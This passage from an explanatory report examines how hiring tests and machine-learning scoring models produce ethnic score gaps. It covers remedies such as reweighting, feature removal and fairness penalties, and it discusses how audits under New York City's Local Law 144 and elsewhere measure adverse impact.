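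Score gaps also depend on how applicants receive and answer the questions. Chan and Schmitt gave the same situational judgment test in writing and on video, and the Black–white gap was significantly smaller on video, partly because applicants had less to read. Other studies found smaller gaps when people answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. But if the job involves reading complicated instructions, a test without reading leaves out a skill the employer needs to measure, and when answers are spoken, applicants' accents can affect their scores.

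Structured interviews ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers by fixed standards, which reduces the influence of first impressions. The score gap between groups is 0.23, compared with 0.32 for unstructured interviews, and their validity is more than twice as high. However, developing them and interviewing each person takes time, so they are hard to use with thousands of applicants.

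Some employers may prefer a different kind of reasoning test, such as the Siena Reasoning Test, which uses unfamiliar logic problems. In research that De Soete and colleagues describe, it had a score gap between groups of 0.38 and validities of 0.25 to 0.48. They caution that some questions need good verbal skills, and that the smaller gap may mean the test measures something other than general ability.

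### Practice and recruitment

Practice materials help people who have never taken this kind of test. A meta-analysis of 107 samples, cited by De Soete and colleagues, found that practice and coaching raised scores on ability tests, especially when combined. But raising everyone's scores doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups. In a study by Schleicher and colleagues, white applicants generally gained more from retaking tests than Black applicants did, especially on written tests. Letting people retake a written test could therefore increase adverse impact, while letting them retake a job simulation could reduce it.

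Wider recruitment can raise or lower the impact ratio depending on who responds, which an employer can't easily predict. Suppose the invented retailer, whose ratio is 0.75, recruits another 500 Black applicants through organisations for experienced sales staff. If 65% of them pass, the number of Black applicants who pass rises from 450 of 1,000 to 775 of 1,500, and the ratio rises to 0.86. If the new applicants tend to score lower, the ratio falls, as in the earlier recruitment example.

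### Changing the order or the pass mark

If pass marks are fixed, moving a test with a large gap to a later stage doesn't change who passes every stage. Someone who would pass an interview and fail an ability test is rejected in either order. The order matters if each stage passes a fixed share of the people who reach it, and in the earlier example the impact ratio was slightly better with the ability test first. Giving the test later does save the employer the cost of testing everyone, and it may discourage fewer applicants at the start.

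Lowering the pass mark improves the impact ratio but loses much of the test's benefit. Suppose an employer uses only test A, with its validity of 0.40 and d of 0.80. If the employer passes 90% of the reference group instead of half, the ratio rises from 0.42 to 0.76. But the reference-group applicants who pass are expected to perform only 0.08 standard deviations above their group's average, instead of 0.32. The employer also needs another way to choose among the extra people who pass, and if that method also produces a gap between groups, part of the improvement will disappear.

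Banding treats close scores as equal because the difference between them could be measurement error. A common width for the band is

1.96 × √2 × standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

For a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.70, the band is about 15 points wide. If the top applicant scores 75, the employer treats everyone who scores 60 or more as equal and chooses among them on some other basis.

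Suppose the reference group averages 50 and another group 48. Hiring the top 2% of the reference group strictly by score gives an impact ratio of 0.61. Treating applicants whose scores fall within a band as equal, and choosing among them at random, raises the ratio to 0.73 but loses more than a third of the expected performance gain. Banding is also awkward to defend, because it treats scores of 60 and 75 as equal but rejects someone who scores 59. De Soete and colleagues conclude that banding seems to reduce adverse impact effectively only when employers prefer minority applicants within the band, which US law prohibits.

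### When an employer uses group membership

Employers can use structured interviews, forced-choice questionnaires and practice materials without knowing applicants' ethnicity, but they need that information to find out whether these methods narrow a gap. DIF analysis and Pareto weighting use group membership at the design stage, to choose items and weights. An employer also uses it when calculating the expected impact ratio to set a pass mark or the order of its tests. All applicants then face the same rules, which is why De Corte and colleagues argue that their method complies with the 1991 ban. After *Ricci*, it is safer to settle the weights before applicants take the tests.

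In targeted recruitment, employers consider group membership when deciding where to advertise, then give everyone who responds the same tests. Employers use an applicant's own ethnicity to choose whom to hire only if they prefer one group within a score band or set a separate pass mark for each group.

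## Reducing disparities by changing the scoring algorithm

A developer who finds a gap between ethnic groups in a machine-learning model's scores can change the data the model learns from, the goal it is trained to meet, or the scores it produces. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (2024), a review of 328 articles by Louis Hickman and colleagues, covers methods of all three kinds. Most of them require the ethnicity of the people in the training data, because deleting that information usually leaves much of the gap.

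### Why deleting ethnicity isn't enough

Suppose a retailer employs equal numbers of white and Black staff who work equally well, but supervisors rate the white staff 70 out of 100 on average and the Black staff 60. A developer trains a model on these ratings, leaving out ethnicity but including whether people live in the north or south of the city. If 80% of the Black staff and 20% of the white staff live in the north, staff from the north average 62 and staff from the south 68, so the model deducts 6 points for living in the north. If applicants live in the same pattern, white applicants will average 66.8 and Black applicants 63.2. One irrelevant feature has then reproduced 3.6 points of the supervisors' 10-point bias. Three such features, unrelated to each other within each group, would reproduce up to 6.6 points.

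Interview transcripts contain thousands of possible proxies like this. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the phrase "my husband". If men get lower ratings, the phrase can raise a speaker's score just because the speaker is probably a woman.

### Changing the training data

Reweighting makes some past employees count for more than others during training, so that good ratings are equally common in every group. Each person's weight is

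weight = (group's share of staff × rating's share of staff) ÷ share of staff with both

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 past employees, of whom 56% got a good rating.

| Past staff | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, good rating | 480 | 0.93 | 448 |
| White, poor rating | 320 | 1.10 | 352 |
| Black, good rating | 80 | 1.40 | 112 |
| Black, poor rating | 120 | 0.73 | 88 |

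After weighting, 56% of each group has a good rating. Weighting would remove the penalty for living in the north, because in that example location was related to ratings only through ethnicity. It wouldn't remove a gap that comes from a feature that predicts ratings within each group and differs on average between groups.

Oversampling has a similar aim, but copies successful minority cases instead of giving them more weight. *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment, led by Hickman, that tested it on 2,501 applicants for American service jobs. The models used questionnaires and interview transcripts to predict whether the employer had passed each applicant. The researchers copied the records of Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed until all groups had the same pass rate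 in the training data. This barely changed the most accurate model. Its impact ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for Black applicants and from 0.61 to 0.65 for Hispanic applicants, while its accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. Accuracy here means agreement with the employer's past decisions, so the experiment can't show whether the models chose better or worse workers.

Developers can also collect better labels. In *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal, 2020), at least five raters from varied ethnic backgrounds scored each video of 810 jobseekers, mostly from the United States, Britain and India. The resulting models' errors differed little by race, with one borderline exception. But the researchers, who worked for an assessment company, dropped raters who disagreed too much with the others, which removes careless raters but could also remove judgements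 common to only one culture.

### Removing features

Vendors commonly say that they remove features that cause group differences, but rarely explain how. Rottman and colleagues, who all worked for HireVue, published a procedure:

1. Train the model on all features and calculate the gap in scores between each group and the highest-scoring group.
2. For each feature, multiply its weight in the model by the difference between the groups' averages on it. This is its contribution to the gap.
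3. Measure how much the feature matters to the predictions, by multiplying the size of its weight by its standard deviation.
4. Divide the contribution to the gap by that importance, and combine the results for all the groups, giving more influence to larger gaps.
5. Remove the features with the highest ratios, retrain the model and repeat.
6. Test each version on people whose data played no part in training, and stop when the gap and the validity are acceptable.

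In a linear model, the ranking does not reflect the size of a feature's weight, because it appears in both steps 2 and 3 and cancels out. Suppose 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants use a certain word, and the groups are the same size. The ratio is 0.23 whether the word adds 2 points or 0.1 points to the score. The procedure can therefore delete a very useful feature as readily as a nearly useless one.

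### Penalising the gap during training

The alternative is to keep every feature and make the model pay for the gap. An ordinary model chooses its weights to minimise its prediction errors. Rottman and colleagues minimised

Σ(y − ŷ)² + α Σw² + β Σ(group's average prediction − overall average prediction)²

where y is a person's actual rating, ŷ is the predicted rating and w is a feature's weight. The α term keeps weights small so that the model doesn't learn accidents of the training data. The last sum covers every group, and β sets how much the gap counts. At β = 0 the model ignores it.

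In the divided city example, the model predicts 65 − w for people in the north and 65 + w for people in the south. Without a penalty, w is 3. Each group's average prediction is 0.6w from the overall average, so the penalty is β × 0.72w². With α ignored and the errors averaged instead of summed, the best w is 3 ÷ (1 + 0.72β). Raising β to 1 cuts w to 1.7 and the gap between groups from 3.6 points to 2.1, and raising it to 10 cuts the gap to 0.4. The predictions lose no useful information, because where people live had no bearing on their work.

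Real features are usually more useful than this. Rottman and colleagues tested both methods on video interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs. The employer later rated the 13,518 it hired. Black teachers' ratings averaged 0.44 standard deviations below white teachers', and the gap grew to 0.62 in scores from a model that used 16,285 features from the transcripts. The impact ratios in the table assume normally distributed scores.

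| Model | Validity | Black–white gap (d) | Impact ratio, half of white applicants pass | Impact ratio, a tenth pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 features removed | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 4,000 features removed | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Penalty, β = 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
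| Penalty, β = 100 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The penalty works better than removal at every level. With β = 1, the employer would lose about 6% of the validity and would satisfy the four-fifths rule if half the white applicants passed. The method can also use data from applicants who weren't hired, since measuring the gap in predictions doesn't require performance ratings.

These results may not hold elsewhere, because the validities are more than twice the average that HireVue reported for its general models, and they come from one employer and a single rating of how good each teacher seemed. Software inferred the applicants' ethnicity, which probably made the gaps look smaller than they were.

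### What the penalty does to individuals

Zhang and colleagues worked out what a model must do to get the best possible trade-off between performance and the impact ratio when it can't see an applicant's ethnicity. It should rank people by

expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the minority group

where both terms depend only on the applicant's features, and a stricter target for the impact ratio requires a larger λ. In effect, applicants get a bonus for resembling the minority group.

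This can hurt minority applicants whose features don't suggest their ethnicity. Suppose one Black applicant has an expected rating of 62 but features that suggest only a 10% probability of being Black. Another has an expected rating of 60 and a probability of 80%. With λ = 5, their scores are 62.5 and 64, so the second applicant ranks higher. In a simulation with five conventional tests and jobs for 30% of applicants, raising the required impact ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered validity from 0.48 to 0.37. The employer hired more minority applicants overall, but more than a fifth of those whom an unconstrained model would have chosen were rejected.

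The validity loss is much larger than in the teaching study. One likely reason is that when a model has 16,285 features, a feature that widens the gap can often be replaced with another that predicts nearly as well, which isn't possible with only five test scores.

Both studies found that reducing the gap also produces differential prediction. In the teaching study, the strongest penalty raised the overprediction of Black teachers' ratings, relative to white teachers', from 0.13 to 0.42 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues found significant differential prediction in 90% of 4,320 simulations and treat it as unfairness. Rottman and colleagues argue that differential prediction is desirable if the ratings are biased, because the model should then depart from them. If the ratings reflect real differences in performance, the model becomes less accurate without correcting any bias. The scores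 and ratings alone are not enough to determine which is true.

### Changing scores after training

Methods applied after training need only the finished scores, so employers can use them even when they can't see inside or change a vendor's model. One such method, reject option classification, treats the scores nearest the pass mark as too uncertain to rely on and decides those cases in favour of the disadvantaged group.

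At the retailer described earlier, white applicants average 50 and Black applicants 46.2, with a standard deviation of 10 and a pass mark of 47.5. Among applicants within 1.9 points of the mark, the algorithm could pass every Black applicant and reject every white applicant. The pass rate would then be 52% for both groups. But this amounts to a pass mark of 45.6 for Black applicants and 49.4 for white applicants, and American law forbids separate marks. Methods that rescale each group's features before training have the same legal problem, since the employer must know an applicant's ethnicity to know which scale to use. Rottman and colleagues warn that computer scientists may not realise that these methods are unlawful in hiring. The remaining option is to treat all scores alike, for example by lowering the pass mark for everyone.

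### Testing models before release

Pymetrics, a vendor of game-based assessments, searched among candidate models instead of adding a penalty. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how a data scientist trained a model on a client's successful employees and looked for the combination of features that predicted best with the smallest gap between groups. The model then scored a separate sample of past players who had stated their sex and ethnicity, usually more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each group. The model passed if the lowest group's selection rate was at least 0.8 times the highest group's at two cutoffs, the top 50% and the top 30% of scores. If no model passed, pymetrics went back to the client to reconsider which employees to use for training.

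Wilson's team at Northeastern University audited this process in 2020 and published the results in 2021. They examined the code for seven completed models, most closely the one that came with its full data. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and didn't use ethnicity as a feature. The auditors also tried and failed to get a biased model through by manipulating the data about employees. However, they found that no software stopped a data scientist from releasing a model without checking it. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague.

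Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. The university received the money before the auditors delivered their findings, and the auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they didn't write or alter the audit's methods or results. The audit's narrow scope matters more than these ties to the company. By agreement, the auditors didn't question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of ethnicity and sex. They also didn't examine whether the games predict performance or how released models treated real applicants.

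### Why a model can pass and then fail

Later records of real applicants showed adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions tested, even though pymetrics had checked its models. The most obvious reason is that the test group, a database of past players balanced by ethnicity, differed from the people who applied. Each job attracts different people from each ethnic group, so groups that score alike in the database can score differently among applicants for a programming job in one city.

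The cut-off can change too. Suppose a model just meets the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 0.80 when 30% of the reference group passes. If the client interviews only the top 5%, the ratio falls to about 0.68 under the normal model.

A model tested on small groups can reach the 0.80 threshold by chance. With 200 people in each of two groups, a model with true pass rates of 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76, would still measure 0.80 or better about a third of the time. A developer who tries several models and keeps one that reaches 0.80 will therefore tend to pick one whose measured ratio is higher than its true ratio. With 2,000 people in each group, the same model would reach 0.80 only about 8% of the time. Large companies can assemble groups of that size, but an employer building its own model usually can't.

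After a scoring algorithm is released, a vendor that pools results from all its clients can miss a disparity between groups at one of them. The check for disparities has to be repeated for each job, using that job's applicants and the employer's actual cut-off.

### Language models

Employers that use a general-purpose language model usually can't retrain it, so they tend to start by removing applicants' names. This leaves other cues to ethnicity, such as affiliations, languages and dialect. It also leaves any preference in the model for experience that one group has had less chance to get.

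Telling the model not to discriminate is easy, but Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions fail in realistic prompts. They then found the patterns of activity inside the models that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them while the models read each résumé. The gaps in interview rates, which had reached 12 percentage points, fell to less than 1 point in most cases and never exceeded 2.5. This is the most promising of these results, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to closed models don't give their customers.

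Further training can shrink a gap considerably, but does not always eliminate it. In the study by Bone and colleagues, it removed two models' clear preference for white names, but some post-trained models slightly favoured Black names. All of these results come from paired comparisons, so they do not show how much a remedy would change the impact ratio among real applicants.

### The dispute over using ethnicity in training

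Supporters of group-aware training argue that it is lawful because the finished model isn't given an applicant's ethnicity. Rottman and colleagues conclude that their methods therefore don't amount to disparate treatment. Zhang and colleagues are critical of the results, but point out that test designers have long done much the same by hand, checking a draft test for adverse impact and then dropping or reweighting parts of it. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* also regards using group data in development as permissible, but found no case law on it.

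Opponents can reply that the formula behind the best trade-off gives applicants a bonus for probably belonging to a minority. A developer who couldn't lawfully add points for being Black would be adding them for features that suggest an applicant is Black. The 1991 ban on altering test scores could cover this practice, and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion on race-neutral measures supports the same conclusion. A Black applicant who lacks those features can also lose a job they would have been offered if nobody had tried to reduce the gap.

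An unconstrained model isn't neutral either if it was trained on biased ratings. The retailer's model subtracted 6 points for living in the north, which was in effect a penalty for probably being Black, and the developer's correction only restored those points. Whether a correction gives a group an unfair advantage or removes an unfair penalty depends on whether the ratings were right. The case for using ethnicity in training is strongest when it leads developers to drop features with no plausible connection to the work, or when separate evidence shows that the ratings were unfair. It is weakest when a heavy training penalty suppresses features that predict sales, error counts or other results that don't depend on a supervisor's opinion.

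## Auditing assessments in use

A model can pass its vendor's tests and still have an adverse impact on real applicants, so someone has to check the results once an employer is using it. A useful audit has seven requirements.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A scope that covers every job, stage and version of the test | The audit clears one stage while the gap arises at another |
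| Outcomes for each job and stage | Totals hide gaps in single jobs |
| Ethnicity as applicants report it, with a count of those who didn't answer | Missing answers can move a ratio to either side of 0.80 |
| A record of every pass mark and when it changed | The audit measures a cut-off that nobody used |
| Evidence of validity | Nobody can tell whether a gap is justified |
| An analyst who sees the raw data and gains nothing from a good result | The client can choose flattering data or bury the report |
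| A duty to act on the result | The employer publishes a bad ratio and carries on |

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants for a job based in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year.

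The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. Two employers in the city can therefore use the same test, but only one of them may need an audit. The official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the software must use a technique such as machine learning to identify which inputs matter and how much. A personality questionnaire with a scoring key that psychologists wrote by hand may be exempt, even if the employer rejects everyone below the pass mark.

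For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The employer must publish the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, the source of the data, and the dates of the audit and of the tool's first use. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but may not infer anyone's ethnicity.

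Local Law 144 sets no passing threshold and requires no evidence of validity. In a worked example in the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". About 64% of Hispanic and 38% of white applicants score above the median, a ratio of 0.58. Under the law, the employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool without showing that "culture fit" predicts anything, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

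Using the median can also make a gap look smaller than it is in practice, because an employer with a stricter cut-off will usually have a lower ratio.

### Few audits, and little checking

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits, and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and outsiders can't check. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

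Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers withheld bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low ratio as evidence, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the law's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

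*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits found by November 2024, 53% of which contained at least one ratio below 0.80. Many audits can contain a low ratio even when few ratios are low overall, because one audit can contain 23 ratios. Some ratios will also be low by chance because the groups are small.

Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data was a bigger problem. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several. Under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. If the people who didn't answer came from the same mix of groups as those who did, the figure is 28%.

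Employers with too little data of their own may use "test data", for which the city has set no standards. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores don't differ by ethnicity except by chance, so such an audit can't detect a biased tool.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper. The city's department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the state's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to send the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They add that the department accepted 10 of the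 13 recommendations in full but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. (Their firm, DCI, sells these audits, so it benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.)

The law remains in force, and the department has become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a larger budget and more staff, and whose early focus includes algorithmic decisions. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Neither change adds a passing threshold or a validity test to the audits.

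### How pooled data hides a gap

An employer can rely on an audit of many employers' combined data if it contributed data to the audit or is using the tool for the first time. Under the city's guidance, those employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position.

Suppose three supermarkets and a bank use the same personality test, with scoring weights that software chooses for each employer.

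| Employer | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three supermarkets | 2,400 of 4,000 (60%) | 1,140 of 2,000 (57%) | 0.95 |
| Bank | 100 of 500 (20%) | 25 of 250 (10%) | 0.50 |
| All four | 2,500 of 4,500 (56%) | 1,165 of 2,250 (52%) | 0.93 |

The bank could lawfully publish the ratio of 0.93. Gerchick and colleagues found signs that employers do share results in this way. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit, and 62% of all the audits didn't make clear which jobs they covered.

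### A whole hiring process in Barcelona

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited every stage at which Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, handled candidates. The data cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022.

The process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns it into filters and keywords. The analyst then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, receives a set of profiles, picks a shortlist by hand and sends it to the employer, who interviews and hires.

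Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates for particular groups and types of job were much less even.

| Comparison | Shortlisting rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% and 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.0% and 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Candidates from other EU countries and from Spain | 5.8% and 10.3% | 0.56 |
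| Candidates from outside the EU and from Spain | 6.5% and 10.3% | 0.63 |

The gaps by origin are the largest, but the evidence for them is the weakest. Origin was missing for 14.5% of records, and the data did not include candidates' language skills, qualifications or experience. Galdón-Clavell reports that the non-EU group had 242 people and that 0.077% of the group reached employers. That percentage can't be based on 242 people, because even one of them would be 0.4%.

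A test of TalentClue alone would miss anything that happened before or after the search. Women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies in real estate and architecture, but 14.6% of those shortlisted. The analysts chose the shortlist, though the platform's ranking may have influenced them. Such a test would also miss which keywords the analysts used and whether they applied the platform's filters for sex and age. People aged 55 and over were 15.6% of the local workforce but didn't appear in the data, perhaps because they never registered or because someone had removed their records.

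The audit couldn't establish which stage caused which gap, because the agency kept no record of keywords, filters or reasons for rejecting people, and TalentClue's matching method was secret. Galdón-Clavell says an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory. That goes too far, because those audits measure the tool's selection rates, including by ethnicity, and needn't conclude whether it discriminates. But combined figures for all jobs would have hidden the gaps at particular salaries.

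An audit's findings can also depend on when it is done. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, without any documented attempt to reduce it.

### Re-scoring one applicant at a time

Impact ratios describe groups, so they are of little use to a rejected applicant who wants to know what went wrong in her own case. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes checking each decision separately. The auditor changes the applicant's protected attributes, such as race, sex and age, to those of the advantaged group, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. If s(x) is the original score and s(x′) the new one, the shift is

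Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

A negative shift means the attributes lowered the score. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, the auditor flags the decision for a person to review. This method is much like a paired audit of real decisions.

Barach tested this on census records, using high income as a stand-in for being hired, and on criminal-justice data. The models were trained for the test. In the census data, changing the attributes reversed 8.0% of decisions, and 0.9% of all decisions changed from rejection to pass. One rejected person's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3. The method's explanation accounted for only 21.5 of those 38 points because it relies on a simplified copy of the model.

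Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the people who were wrongly rejected in this sense. This is of limited use because the calculation has already identified all of them.

The altered applicant may not resemble any real person. If an auditor changes a 52-year-old's age to 35 but leaves in her 30 years of experience, the record implies that she started work at five. If the auditor changes a Guatemalan immigrant's ethnicity to white American but keeps her schools and first language, the model scores a combination that hardly exists, and the score may be unreliable. The new score shows only how the model uses the inputs that the auditor changed, not how the applicant would have done if she had grown up in the other group, with different schools and jobs.

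Choosing those inputs is hard in hiring. Commercial tools usually don't take race and sex as inputs, as Barach's models did, so an auditor would have to decide which words, places or answers stand in for ethnicity. A personality questionnaire may have no such input that an auditor could sensibly change. Even in the census data, correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio by race only from 0.39 to 0.58, because education and working hours also differed between the groups.

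### What public documents reveal

People without access to a tool can still learn something about it from its manuals and advertising. The ACLU used such materials to write short fact sheets, called model cards, on three Aon products. Aon now faces a lawsuit over its assessments.

The ACLU's *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024) is the most informative source. It describes a memory game that Aon recommends for screening people out early. In Aon's own study, every non-white group scored lower on average than white test-takers, and the gap was largest for Black test-takers. Aon nevertheless advertised its assessments as having "no adverse impact". A gap in averages doesn't prove that claim false for every employer, but it makes the claim hard to defend in general, because a high enough pass mark would turn almost any gap into a low ratio between the groups' pass rates.

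The other two cards show the limits of this approach. Aon's manual for its personality test, ADEPT-15, was public when the ACLU first used it but no longer is. For the video interview, which transcribes speech and scores the text on the same personality traits, the ACLU found no public evidence on validity or adverse impact. It inferred a risk of racial bias from research on other speech-recognition systems. The ACLU could not report pass marks or pass rates for real applicants in any of the cards. It also wrote them while pursuing complaints against Aon, so it had a reason to stress the risks.

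Gerchick and Akselrod explain in *The Critical Role of Research in the Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* (2024) that vendors and employers rarely disclose their data, so they largely shape what researchers can study.

### Who does the audit

| Auditor | Access | Incentive | What such audits have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Code, scores and data from many clients | To sell the tool | HireVue reported minimal group differences; pymetrics found no cause for concern in its pooled results |
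| Auditor whom the vendor or employer pays | Whatever the client provides | To be hired again | The 2021 pymetrics audit confirmed that the company tested its models as it said; about half of New York's published audits have a ratio below 0.80 |
| Regulator | Can demand records when it investigates | Depends on politics and budget | The EEOC found probable adverse impact at Best Buy and CVS; New York's department found one problem in 32 audits |
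| Independent researcher | Public documents, fictitious applications, or data that a vendor agrees to share | To publish notable results | Adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of pymetrics positions |

The three audits of pymetrics could all be accurate, since one examined pooled results, another examined the code, and the third examined results by position. Independent auditors can learn less without data, as the ACLU's model cards show. But researchers obtained the position-level records only because pymetrics agreed to share them, and a vendor with worse results would have less reason to agree.

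New York's rules bar auditors who work for the employer or vendor, helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The client still chooses the auditor, and can withhold an unfavourable report at the risk of a fine. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit with a public agency before using the tool, which would make bad results harder to hide. They also want auditors to be able to run their own tests on the tool.

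### An audit of one personality test at four employers

The supermarkets and the bank could learn much more from their shared test than just the pooled ratio of 0.93. The results in these steps are invented.

1. Agree on terms before anyone sees the data. The auditor gets individual records, the right to publish, and a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. Each employer writes down what it will do if a job shows adverse impact.
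2. List every job, the stage at which applicants take the test, the scoring weights, and each pass mark with its dates.
3. Collect each applicant's answers, score and later outcomes, along with self-reported ethnicity and first language. Include people who started the test and gave up.
4. Calculate the impact ratio for each job and stage, with a significance test and a confidence interval. The bank's ratio is 0.50, and chance is a poor explanation (z = 3.5).
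5. Check whether the bank's stricter pass mark explains the difference. The supermarkets' pass rates imply a gap of about 0.08 standard deviations. With that gap, the bank's ratio would be 0.90, so the pass mark explains little. The bank's own pass rates imply a gap of 0.44.
6. Compare the scoring weights. The bank's model gives half its weight to sociability, and the supermarkets' models give it a tenth. The auditor re-scores the bank's applicants with the supermarkets' weights and passes the same total of 125. Now 90 white and 35 Black applicants pass, and the ratio is 0.78.
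7. Look for items that work differently between groups. Pooling all four employers' answers makes sense here, because the questions are the same everywhere and the analysis needs many people.
8. Check whether each set of weights predicts performance at the bank. If scores correlate 0.20 with ratings for 100 recruits, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.38. That is too wide to show that either set is better, so the auditor also looks for studies of similar jobs at other banks.
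9. Unless there is good evidence that sociability matters in the job, the bank uses the other weights for its next round of applicants. It doesn't re-score people who have already applied, which would be legally risky after *Ricci*.
10. Publish the results for every job, including those with too few applicants to judge. Repeat the audit every year, and sooner if the weights, the pass mark or the mix of applicants changes.
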